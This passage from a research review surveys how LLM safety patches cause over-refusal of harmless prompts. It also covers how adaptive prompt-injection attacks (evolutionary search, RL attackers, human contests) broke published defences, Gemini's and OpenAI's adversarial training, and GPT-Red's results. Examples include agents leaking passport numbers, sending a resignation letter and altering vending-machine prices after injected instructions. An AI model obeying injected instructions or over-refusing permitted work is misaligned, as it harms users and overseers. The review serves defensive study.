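| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1, 98.6 | 95.6, 66.8 | 82.5, 82.4 | 87.9, 84.4 | 92.5, 94.2 |
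| Mistral 7B | 32.2, 99.2 | 89.9, 63.2 | 67.5, 91.4 | 77.2, 96.0 | 73.2, 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2, 97.1 | 88.4, 47.8 | 81.5, 70.8 | 88.5, 65.3 | 87.7, 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2, 98.8 | 87.1, 28.4 | 58.5, 76.8 | 87.6, 86.7 | 65.8, 94.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0, 98.6 | 62.5, 94.5 | 44.6, 94.6 | 73.6, 84.2 | 79.7, 74.8 |

Every method made every model refuse more of the harmful variants, but also more of the harmless neighbours. The worst case was Gemma with AST, which refused about 70% of the harmless neighbours, up from about 1% before the patch. AdaSteer blocked as many harmful variants on the same model and let it answer 86.7% of the harmless neighbours, so most of the refusals AST added there were avoidable.

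However, no method was reliably selective. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which introduced the method of the same name, reports that the method leaves the activations of harmless prompts largely unchanged. The results for Qwen, Mistral and Gemma fit that report, but the patched Llama 3.1 8B refused about a quarter of the harmless neighbours. On Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, AlphaSteer did the most damage and AST almost the least. Canesse and colleagues tuned each method separately for each model, so these differences may partly reflect the strengths they chose.

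The kinds of harmless prompts blocked also varied. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer mostly blocked harmless prompts that shared a harmful prompt's structure, and few that shared only its words. Standard tests of over-refusal tend to use harmless prompts with alarming words, so they could miss this problem.

The main pattern seems reliable. WildGuard's labels matched human labels on 92.6% of a sample of 202 replies. It missed refusals more often than it wrongly reported them, so the true damage may be slightly greater than measured. When another model wrote the neighbouring prompts, the average ranking of the methods stayed the same, though some individual scores changed by about 10 points.

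### Why broader tests miss the damage

CAST lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 0.07 points, but lowered its score on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones by 26.3. On Gemma the losses were 0.52 and 22.0 points. Few MMLU questions resemble a request for a weapon or a fraud scheme, so CAST rarely pushes the model to refuse them. MMLU scores did fall when Mou and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, because those models got worse at almost everything.

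A patch can also reduce general ability more than it affects harmless prompts similar to the attacks. AlphaSteer lowered Mistral's score by 10.3 points on MMLU but by only 3.4 on those prompts, so PatchBench can't replace a test of general ability.

Measuring refusals in ordinary traffic may reveal little about how a patch affects harmless prompts that resemble the failure it targets. Suppose one harmless prompt in 1,000 resembles a patched failure, and the patch makes the model refuse a quarter of those. The overall refusal rate rises by 0.025 percentage points, or one extra refusal for every 4,000 harmless prompts. But the refusals would fall mainly on people whose work involves the subject, such as toxicologists or security analysts, who might find the model much less useful.

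### Fine-tuning and other limits

PatchBench tested only steering, but fine-tuning can have the same effect. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful intent from the harmful requests in a refusal-training set and kept the rest of the wording. A version of Llama 3 8B refused 4% of these harmless prompts before refusal training and 100% after training on refusals alone. When harmless examples made up 80% of the training weight, it still refused 71%. It also refused 45% of looser paraphrases that left out some of the original details.

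Xue and colleagues argue that models refuse harmless prompts because training links refusal to every part of a harmful request, including innocent parts such as "create a video". They therefore trained the model on harmless prompts made from the harmful ones. Using 248 of these instead of about 22,000 general instructions cut refusals of school mathematics questions from 96% to 1%. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, refusals fell from almost 100% to 59%. However, attack success on one test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The model was an "uncensored" version with most of its refusals removed, so the figures may not apply to ordinary chat models.

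PatchBench's harmful variants are simple rewrites, so a high score isn't evidence that a patch would stop an unseen attack family or an adaptive attacker. Even the two failures that Canesse and colleagues present as typical are harmful questions with no real disguise. The team also fitted one steering setting per model to cover all kinds of failure, instead of a separate patch for each kind.

### When patches accumulate

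A developer who patches every reported failure may end up with dozens. Arif and colleagues tested three patches on Llama 2 7B, meant to reduce toxic language, gender bias and compliance with harmful requests, in that order. They tried training one prefix on the three tasks in turn, placing three prefixes one after another, and averaging three separately trained prefixes. The toxicity column shows the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic reply in 25 tries.

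| Patch | Toxic replies | Sentences with gendered words | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% | 10% |
| Toxicity prefix only | 43% | 70% | not reported |
| One prefix, trained in turn | 85% | 18% | 94% |
| Three prefixes in a row | 93% | 22% | 100% |
| Average of three prefixes | 99% | 56% | 8% |

The last patch worked well in the first two combinations, but most of the improvement in toxicity disappeared. Much of that loss came with the third patch. After two rounds of training on one prefix, the toxicity figure was 58%, and mixing old examples into the second round did not change it. Averaging the prefixes removed nearly all the benefits.

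Mou and colleagues had better results when they divided their 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and added them in successive rounds of LoRA training. Attack success on Qwen fell from 40% to 33%, then 22%, then 15%, and the MMLU score dropped by less than a point. Training on all 15 types at once was more effective, cutting attack success to 8%. One likely reason the rounds didn't undo each other is that they all taught the model to refuse jailbreaks, whereas Arif and colleagues' patches had three different aims. But Mou and colleagues don't report whether the first group of attacks stayed blocked after later rounds.

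Studies of other kinds of patch also disagree. In a case study in *DELMAN* (2025), which edits a model's weights to block jailbreaks, later edits did not interfere with earlier ones. *RESCUE* (2026) repaired five kinds of mathematical error in turn, and later repairs reduced the effectiveness of earlier ones by at most 8 percentage points. *Trace2Skill* (2026) patched the written instructions of AI agents. One patch fixed 57 tasks and broke 21, while another fixed 26 and broke 46, and most of the broken tasks were unrelated to the patch.

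*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to combine several steering vectors had mixed results. It finds that combinations can work if each vector is applied at a suitable layer and strength, but it tested at most three at a time.

Canesse and colleagues leave the combined effect of many patches on harmless prompts to future work. If each of 50 patches blocked 1% of a toxicologist's harmless questions, together they would block about 40% if they acted independently (1 − 0.99^50), but only 1% if they all blocked the same questions.

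## Twelve defences tested by attackers who adapt

Researchers tested most of the add-on patches with attacks chosen in advance. In October 2025, Nasr and 13 colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations reported breaking 12 published defences with attacks that adapted to the defence. Against most of the 12, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

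### An attacker who knows the defence

Developers can easily fit a defence to a static test. Some developers had also run automated searches for new attacks, but Nasr and colleagues found that they usually used a general-purpose method from earlier work without adapting it to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues assumed a much stronger attacker, who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Depending on the experiment, the attacker could see the model's weights, numerical scores or only the model's output. Each attack repeated the same loop of proposing candidates, scoring them and using the best ones to produce the next batch. There were four versions of this loop:

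- *Gradient-based search* uses the model's weights to estimate which changes to a text would make the forbidden result more likely.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains an attacker model on the results of its own attempts.
- *Evolutionary search* has a language model write new versions of promising earlier attempts.
- *Human red-teaming* relies on people, in this case more than 500 entrants in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

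For each defence, the team chose the attack methods that seemed most likely to work. They tested most defences against prompt injection in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent reads messages and files and can act on them. The automated search covered 80 cases, and an attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task. They also checked successes by hand, because automated attacks sometimes got high scores without actually succeeding.

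### Defences trained on known attacks

Three of the twelve defences fine-tune a model on examples of attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign are meant to stop prompt injection. They mark which part of the input is outside data, then train the model to ignore instructions there. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks.

Reinforcement learning found attacks that beat StruQ in every case tested and Circuit Breakers on 100% of harmful requests. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's static test, but evolutionary search raised it to 96%.

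MetaSecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, so the original model is the baseline. Across the 80 cases, static attacks succeeded 35% of the time on the original and 5% on MetaSecAlign. Evolutionary search succeeded 100% of the time on the original and 96% on MetaSecAlign. When it succeeded, the search took a median of 14 attempts on the original and 37 on MetaSecAlign. The training made attacks harder, but 37 attempts are not many for an automated system.

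Nasr and colleagues compare this to image classifiers that were trained on weak perturbations and failed against stronger ones. They argue that developers need to search for strong attacks during training. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which describes the model, now acknowledges that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

By May 2025, an independent evaluation had already found problems with StruQ and SecAlign, the forerunner of MetaSecAlign (Jia, Shao and colleagues, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*). Jia and colleagues tested the defences with a wide range of injected instructions, whereas the developers had relied mainly on one. The table shows average attack success for each of two benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

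| Model | Handwritten attack | Optimised strings | Optimised strings adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no patch | 0.52, 0.46 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.03, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.88 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.06, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.72 | 0.46, 0.88 |

In the developers' own tests, optimised strings had scored 0.04 against StruQ and 0 against SecAlign. Most of the increase for StruQ appeared before anyone adapted the attack to it. This suggests StruQ had trouble with new injected instructions even when the attack method was familiar.

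Both patches still stopped most handwritten attacks. Optimised strings are harder to produce because this optimisation method needs the model's weights. Jia and colleagues tested them on only 50 cases from one benchmark and 25 from the other. The patches also made the model less useful. Its score on one benchmark of ordinary tasks fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) beat eight defences more than half the time in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. One was adversarial fine-tuning, which had cut the success rate of ordinary attacks on a small agent from 56% to 12%. Strings optimised against the fine-tuned agent pushed the rate back above 50%. The training data contained only attacks that the agent had already resisted, which may explain why the protection was fragile. Zhan and colleagues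 used 100 test cases and two small open models, and assumed that the attacker had full access to the agent and its defences.

### Filters and other defences

Four of the twelve defences are filters. The table shows how Nasr and colleagues got past them when the agent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's leading models in 2025. The second column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

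| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Evolutionary search success | Median attempts when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard was the hardest to beat, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it in place. PromptGuard caused little interference with ordinary work but stopped hardly any attacks. Jia and colleagues found that an earlier version of PromptGuard flagged 89% of the harmless texts in one of their benchmarks.

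Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to deploy and can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. The results against static attacks support this for PIGuard and, to some extent, for Protect AI, but the other two filters barely reduced the success of even these simple attacks.

Three more defences change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the outside text. Adaptive attacks beat each of them at least 95% of the time in the main tests. The last two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Evolutionary search beat one of these, MELON, 76% of the time with no information about how it works and 95% of the time with a full description.

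Evolutionary search was less successful against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model. Static attacks never worked on it, while the search worked 75% of the time with no added defence and 49% of the time with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates.

### People and automated search

People did better than the automated search in the 29 scenarios that both attempted. Evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 attempts at each, while the human participants together succeeded in all 29.

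That comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded, whereas the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted every scenario. The best succeeded in 75% of scenarios, and the other two did worse than the search.

Most human attempts failed. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro without MELON and 0.4% with it. A defence that somebody eventually breaks can therefore still stop most attempts. But in another scenario, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 24% with PromptGuard and 9% without it. These rates probably depend heavily on who the attackers were.

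### One attempt and fifteen

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much attackers gain from further attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in 21 scenarios. First attempts succeeded 0% of the time against Claude and GPT and 1% against Gemini. With up to 15 attempts, the rates were 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT and 16.8% against Gemini.

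Repetition alone could explain much of that increase, since 15 independent tries, each with a 1% chance of success, would produce at least one success about 14% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control experiment on three scenarios, in which all attackers had the same number of tries. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those without this history won none of 36, so learning from failure made a large difference.

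The defender normally started each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. In another experiment, letting it remember them cut attack success from 57% to 31%. Memory would not help against an attacker who can open a new session for every attempt.

### How realistic the attacker is

Many real attackers have fewer advantages than these. Someone who hides instructions in an e-mail may never see how the agent responds, and hundreds of failed attempts could attract attention. Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the system and has ample resources. By this standard, a defence that fails after a day of computing on ordinary hardware is not secure. The successful searches also used far fewer attempts than allowed, with medians between 13 and 110.

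An attacker could practise in private on the same product, which is more useful than practising on a different model. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Their best method succeeded only about 5% of the time on GPT-5, even with direct access to it, compared with 45% on a small Qwen model. Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, which worked again 67% of the time on the same model but only 12% of the time on others.

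The evolutionary search also received each filter's verdict and confidence score, which a deployed product would probably hide. This objection applies less to the contest, whose participants produced hundreds of successful attacks against the filters without knowing which defences they faced. However, they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which an outsider sending an e-mail cannot do.

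Companies can also combine several defences, whereas Nasr and colleagues mostly tested research prototypes one at a time. They argue that adding more filters doesn't solve the problem, but combining defences helped in some of their tests. Adding PIGuard to MetaSecAlign reduced the success rate of evolutionary search from 96% to 64%.

They left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because their attacks could not have worked in most of the scenarios. Such defences suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. Ordinary code can also check the model's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but checking the output with code prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks. The task was to protect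 secrets planted in advance, which code can recognise more easily than harmful advice. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that nobody yet knows whether controls outside the model can withstand strong adaptive attacks in general.

Nasr and colleagues counted attempts but did not report what each break cost. The cost matters because a breakable defence can still deter attackers if breaking it costs more than they would gain. That cost now appears to be low. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, rebuilt the evolutionary search with cheaper models and can run up to 800 attempts on each of the 80 AgentDojo cases for less than $200 in total, or under $2.50 per case.

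### Training on stronger attacks

One successful attack method is enough to disprove a claim that a defence stops nearly every attack, and Nasr and colleagues disproved that claim for most of the twelve defences. The defences may still be useful, since several stopped static attacks or forced attackers to make more attempts. The study does not settle whether training on stronger attacks would work better.

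Chen and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the twelve-defence study, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B. For each training example, an automated attacker tested 240 candidates and kept the one that worked best on the model at that point in training. They also changed what the model learns to imitate. MetaSecAlign's training discourages the model from moving too far from its original response to an attack, even though that response is often unsafe. The new method, SecPO, instead aims for

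P(answer | input with attack) = P_original(answer | same input without attack)

They then used the attacks found on Llama to train a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B. The table shows results for Qwen on AgentDojo, using the evolutionary search from the twelve-defence study.

| Training | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Evolutionary search success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 90% | 27% | 81% |
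| MetaSecAlign method | 88% | 2% | 79% |
| SecPO with stronger attacks | 91% | 0% | 9% |

The two patches did almost equally well on the static test, but only SecPO held up well against the adaptive attack. It also raised the average cost of a successful break from $5.92 to $34.90. Its training examples contained no agent tasks and came from a different search method, so the protection generalised beyond them. Both changes contributed in a separate test on Llama, where stronger training attacks cut the success of evolutionary search from 89% to 29% and the new training target cut it further to 12%.

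Chen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may defeat their model. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind show how much such results can depend on the attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They had 16 AI agents share notes while searching for attacks in 100 scenarios. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted nearly every attack within 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker, attacks succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full 320.

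Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the model. The attacker's goals were also harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, and a model may be more willing to carry these out than an obvious theft.

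## Gemini and ChatGPT Atlas: training against an in-house attacker

Google and OpenAI both train deployed models against automated attackers they build themselves. The attacker searches for prompt injections, the developer trains the model on the ones that work, and the attacker then searches for injections that work on the new model. This loop can fix a weakness before any outsider finds it, whereas Peng and colleagues' filters could learn from a jailbreak only after somebody had used it.

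A model trained this way may learn to ignore injected instructions in general, or it may learn to resist only the attacks found so far. In the second case, the developer has to keep finding new attacks before anyone else does.

### Stealing a passport number

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that Google DeepMind built for its Gemini models. In the test, a user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number, and then asks Gemini to summarise the latest e-mail. That e-mail comes from an attacker and contains hidden instructions. The attack succeeds only if Gemini uses its e-mail tool to send the correct number to the attacker's address. In another version, the attacker shares a calendar event and tries to get Gemini to copy the number into the event's description.

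The attacker doesn't know the number and can't see the conversation, so a single hostile message has to work in many different conversations:

max over *x* of E₍*c*₎ [ *A*(*c*, *x*) ]

*x* is the message and *c* is a conversation. *A* is 1 if Gemini sends the right secret to the right place, and 0 otherwise. In Mądry and colleagues' image problem, the attacker could choose a different perturbation for each picture. This attacker has the harder task of finding one message that works across conversations, but can then send it to any number of people.

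The researchers used three automated attackers. One added random characters to the message, another rewrote it in ordinary language, and the third rewrote it with advice from a second model. The researchers wrote 2,000 artificial conversations for each scenario. They used some of these to develop the attacks and tested the best message on 500 others.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, tested without any defences, was very easy to fool. In each of 12 scenarios, which combined three kinds of secret, two tools and two text formats, at least one attacker found a message that worked in over 70% of the test conversations. A highly successful message cost less than $10 to produce. Long secrets were harder to steal, probably because Gemini had to copy every character correctly. The public version of Gemini had further safeguards, so real attackers would not have achieved these rates.

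### Eight defences that leave the model unchanged

Before retraining Gemini, Shi and colleagues tried eight defences that add text to the prompt, paraphrase the outside text or check for an attack. They ran each attacker against the undefended model to produce a non-adaptive attack, and against the defended model to produce an adaptive one. In 16 of the 24 pairings of attacker and defence, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the non-adaptive one.

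In the other eight pairings, the adaptive attack did worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the attacker poor feedback without removing the weakness, much as flat gradients hid weaknesses in some image classifiers. Testing only with adaptive attacks would have made those defences look stronger than they were, so testers should also try attacks developed on the undefended model.

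The best of the eight was a warning against revealing private information, placed after the outside text. With this warning, the attacker that rewrote messages in ordinary language succeeded only 10.8% of the time in the calendar scenario. Similar instructions placed before the outside text helped much less. The drawback is that users sometimes want an agent to share private information, for instance when it books a flight.

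### How Google trained Gemini 2.5

The team built its training data in three steps:

1. Write a wide range of conversations, with different tools, topics and kinds of private information.
2. Run the automated attackers, then have a model turn their best messages into thousands of variations. Keep the ones that fool Gemini.
3. Run Gemini on the same conversations with the warning added, and keep its answers when the attack fails. Have a second model discard any answer that still follows the attacker's instructions.

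Each training example pairs a conversation containing an attack with a safe answer, in which Gemini does what the user asked and ignores the attacker. Since Gemini wrote these answers itself, they resemble its usual output, which lowers the risk that training will damage other abilities. Google also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need prepared answers.

The researchers kept some tools, including the calendar tool, out of the training data to test whether the protection would carry over to them. The training data did include the e-mail tool. The table shows results for passport numbers. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the number of queries the attacker sent the model to find its best message.

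| Attacker | Tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites in ordinary language | E-mail | 99.8%, 2,700 | 53.6%, 2,160 |
| Rewrites with a second model's advice | E-mail | 66.2%, 540 | 40.8%, 1,560 |
| Adds random characters | E-mail | 74.8%, 12,519 | 4.2%, 12,519 |
| Rewrites in ordinary language | Calendar | 100%, 4,320 | 94.6%, 2,160 |
| Rewrites with a second model's advice | Calendar | 96.8%, 16,740 | 59.6%, 12,480 |
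| Adds random characters | Calendar | 98.6%, 125,188 | 0%, none worked |

The average success rate fell by 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. That is a relative reduction of slightly more than half, not the 47% that Shi and colleagues report. The best attack matters more than the average, because a real attacker can choose the method. It still worked 53.6% of the time with the e-mail tool and 94.6% with the calendar. The attackers needed fewer queries in three of the five cases that have figures for both models.

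Training almost eliminated attacks that used random characters but did much less against attacks in ordinary language. Shi and colleagues think one reason is that Gemini 2.5 is the more capable of the two models. In their tests of successive versions since early 2024, models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack. The two models also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

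A static test alone would have overstated Gemini 2.5's robustness. The team first gave the model 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed on Gemini 2.0, with five tools that were not in the training data. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. The 94.6% success rate came only from searching for new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. That search used the same method as one of the attackers that generated the training data, so Gemini 2.5 was vulnerable even to new messages from a familiar attacker, at least with an unfamiliar tool. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can quantify protection against untried attack methods.

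Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had cut the rate on Gemini 2.0 from 100% to 10.8%, so it probably accounts for most of the combined protection. Shi and colleagues don't say whether the attacker had a chance to adapt to the combination.

Google found no noticeable loss of general ability after the adversarial training. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, which was level with other leading models. A stricter test would compare the model with a copy that had no adversarial training.

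### An attacker that can read the agent's reasoning

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025. In its agent mode, a model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, often while logged in to their accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a security update the company released after its own automated attacker found a new class of attack.

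The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which works out how the browser agent would respond. The simulator returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which the attacker can use to revise the injection several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to the public, so outside attackers have less to learn from.

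Reinforcement learning suits this work because the reward can come long after the steps that led to it. Earlier automated attackers mostly caused simple failures, such as a single unwanted action. OpenAI's attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks that take tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, it planted an e-mail in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the e-mail and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

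OpenAI trains new versions of the agent mainly against the attacks that currently work. It also uses the records of these attacks to improve monitoring, the instructions in the agent's prompt and other safeguards outside the model. If OpenAI sees a new technique in real use, it can imitate the technique and put it through the same process. The December update gave every Atlas user a newly trained agent.

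OpenAI gives no attack success rates for Atlas before or after the update. It also doesn't report how many attacks the system found, how many still worked after training, or whether the new agent refused more legitimate tasks. It says the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. This is evidence that the search is useful, but it doesn't measure how well the resulting patch works.

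OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. It advises users to keep the agent logged out where possible, give it specific tasks and check any action it asks them to confirm.

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, who thinks automated testing can catch obvious failures but leaves the underlying problem in place. He wants clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow.

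OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people. Such an attack can look like a reasonable request from a colleague, so an agent can't identify it by its wording alone.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduces a more general attacker and gives many of the figures missing from the Atlas announcement. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside defender models. It rewarded GPT-Red for causing a genuine failure and the defenders for resisting the attack while still finishing their original task, so a defender that refused everything would do badly.

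GPT-Red also works on scenarios it was not trained on. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public prompt-injection competition with staff from several AI companies and the US and British governments. OpenAI recreated the competition's scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers.

It also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. An outside attacker might not have such an accurate copy to practise on.

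OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.3, but the finished GPT-Red could still break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. Training against earlier attackers had not made those models safe from a stronger one, which suggests that repeated training against in-house attackers was only keeping pace with them.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Sol, the largest model in that family, failed on only 0.05% of what OpenAI calls direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Attacks hidden in outside content succeeded more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates of 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the latter two being smaller models. These attacks worked slightly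 more often against the largest model, which is consistent with Google's experience that capability doesn't guarantee robustness.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker and these results against it are impressive, but it also supplied the training data. Image classifiers trained on FGSM attacks likewise did very well against FGSM but failed completely against PGD. GPT-Red's attacks are far more varied than FGSM's, so training on them should protect against a wider range of attacks, but testing with GPT-Red can't show how much wider.

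An early version of GPT-Red discovered what OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks, which worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, although an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed with a method OpenAI has known about for several versions.

OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce general ability and attributes the gains to better resistance to malicious instructions rather than to more refusals.

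### Attack rates from one version to the next

OpenAI's longest public series covers known attacks. OpenAI gives the share that each model resists, which the table converts to attack success rates.

| Model | Attacks through connected apps | Attacks through search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | not reported |
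| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 9% |

Known attacks would become less effective whether the training generalised or only covered more of them, so we can't tell from this series which happened. The figures can also change after a model's release. VentureBeat reports a score for GPT-5.5 equivalent to 3.7%, but the later series gives 0%. OpenAI retests recent versions of its older models, so an update after launch could explain the difference.

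OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops both tests because recent models score too highly for them to be useful. On the GPT-Red test with attacks hidden in outside content, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. If 10,000 agents each read one such attack, about 21 would follow it, so even that rate could matter to someone who sends attacks in bulk. Most real attackers would probably write weaker attacks than GPT-Red, and safeguards outside the model would stop some of the attacks that the model follows.

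Anthropic also publishes detailed figures, but they are hard to compare because its tests have changed. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts at each browser scenario. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate and calls this a meaningful risk. That figure is the share of attacks that worked, so the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack could be much higher.

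Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse when it operated a computer through its screen. According to VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards. *Prompt Injection Robustness* lists a single-attempt rate of 0.43% for the later Claude Mythos Preview.

Progress has not been steady. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent before safeguards. That model also did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 0% for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 2%. The result is also weak evidence about other kinds of work.

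Google has published less in its model cards, the documents that accompany new releases. VentureBeat found no attack success rate for prompt injection in Gemini 3's model card. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that Gemini models were the most vulnerable of 14 models on ART, an outside benchmark, with attack success rates of up to 75.6% after 100 attempts, compared with 4.8% for Mythos Preview.

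Newer Gemini models appear to be much harder to attack. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, but PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in making its test look difficult. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon was vulnerable mainly to an attacker as capable as itself.

### Attacks from outside the loop

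Attacks that did not come from the developer's own attacker provide better evidence about generalisation. Gray Swan, the company that hosted the public competition, maintains a benchmark of successful attacks from such contests. The table gives each model's estimated attack success rate after 15 attempts per scenario.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra, 8.5% |
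| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, 5.5% | Claude Opus 5, 2.0% |

Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because the two companies may have used different sets of attacks. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. Astra was tested with its safeguards on, so some of its improvement may not come from training.

Astra's gain on this outside test is smaller than on OpenAI's own. Failures against GPT-Red fell about 18-fold, while attack success on the Gray Swan test fell about threefold. The first figure is for single attempts and the second is for up to 15, but that explains little of the gap. If the 15 attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, still less than a fourfold drop. The training seems to protect best against the attacker OpenAI trained against, but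 it also helps, to a smaller but useful degree, against other people's attacks.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests had similar results. Half the prompts in its static tests of Astra came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. OpenAI also tested Astra against adaptive attackers quite different from those used in training, and Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. OpenAI calls this promising evidence that the robustness generalises.

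But the Gray Swan attacks are a fixed set, and nobody wrote them for Astra. Gemini 2.5 also did well against attacks developed on its predecessor, but it did worse when Google searched for new attacks against it. For GPT-5.6, the equivalent test would be to train a new version of GPT-Red against the finished model and measure how often its attacks succeed. Li and colleagues' guarantee for retraining doesn't establish that the model is robust, because it holds only if the attacker always finds the best reply.

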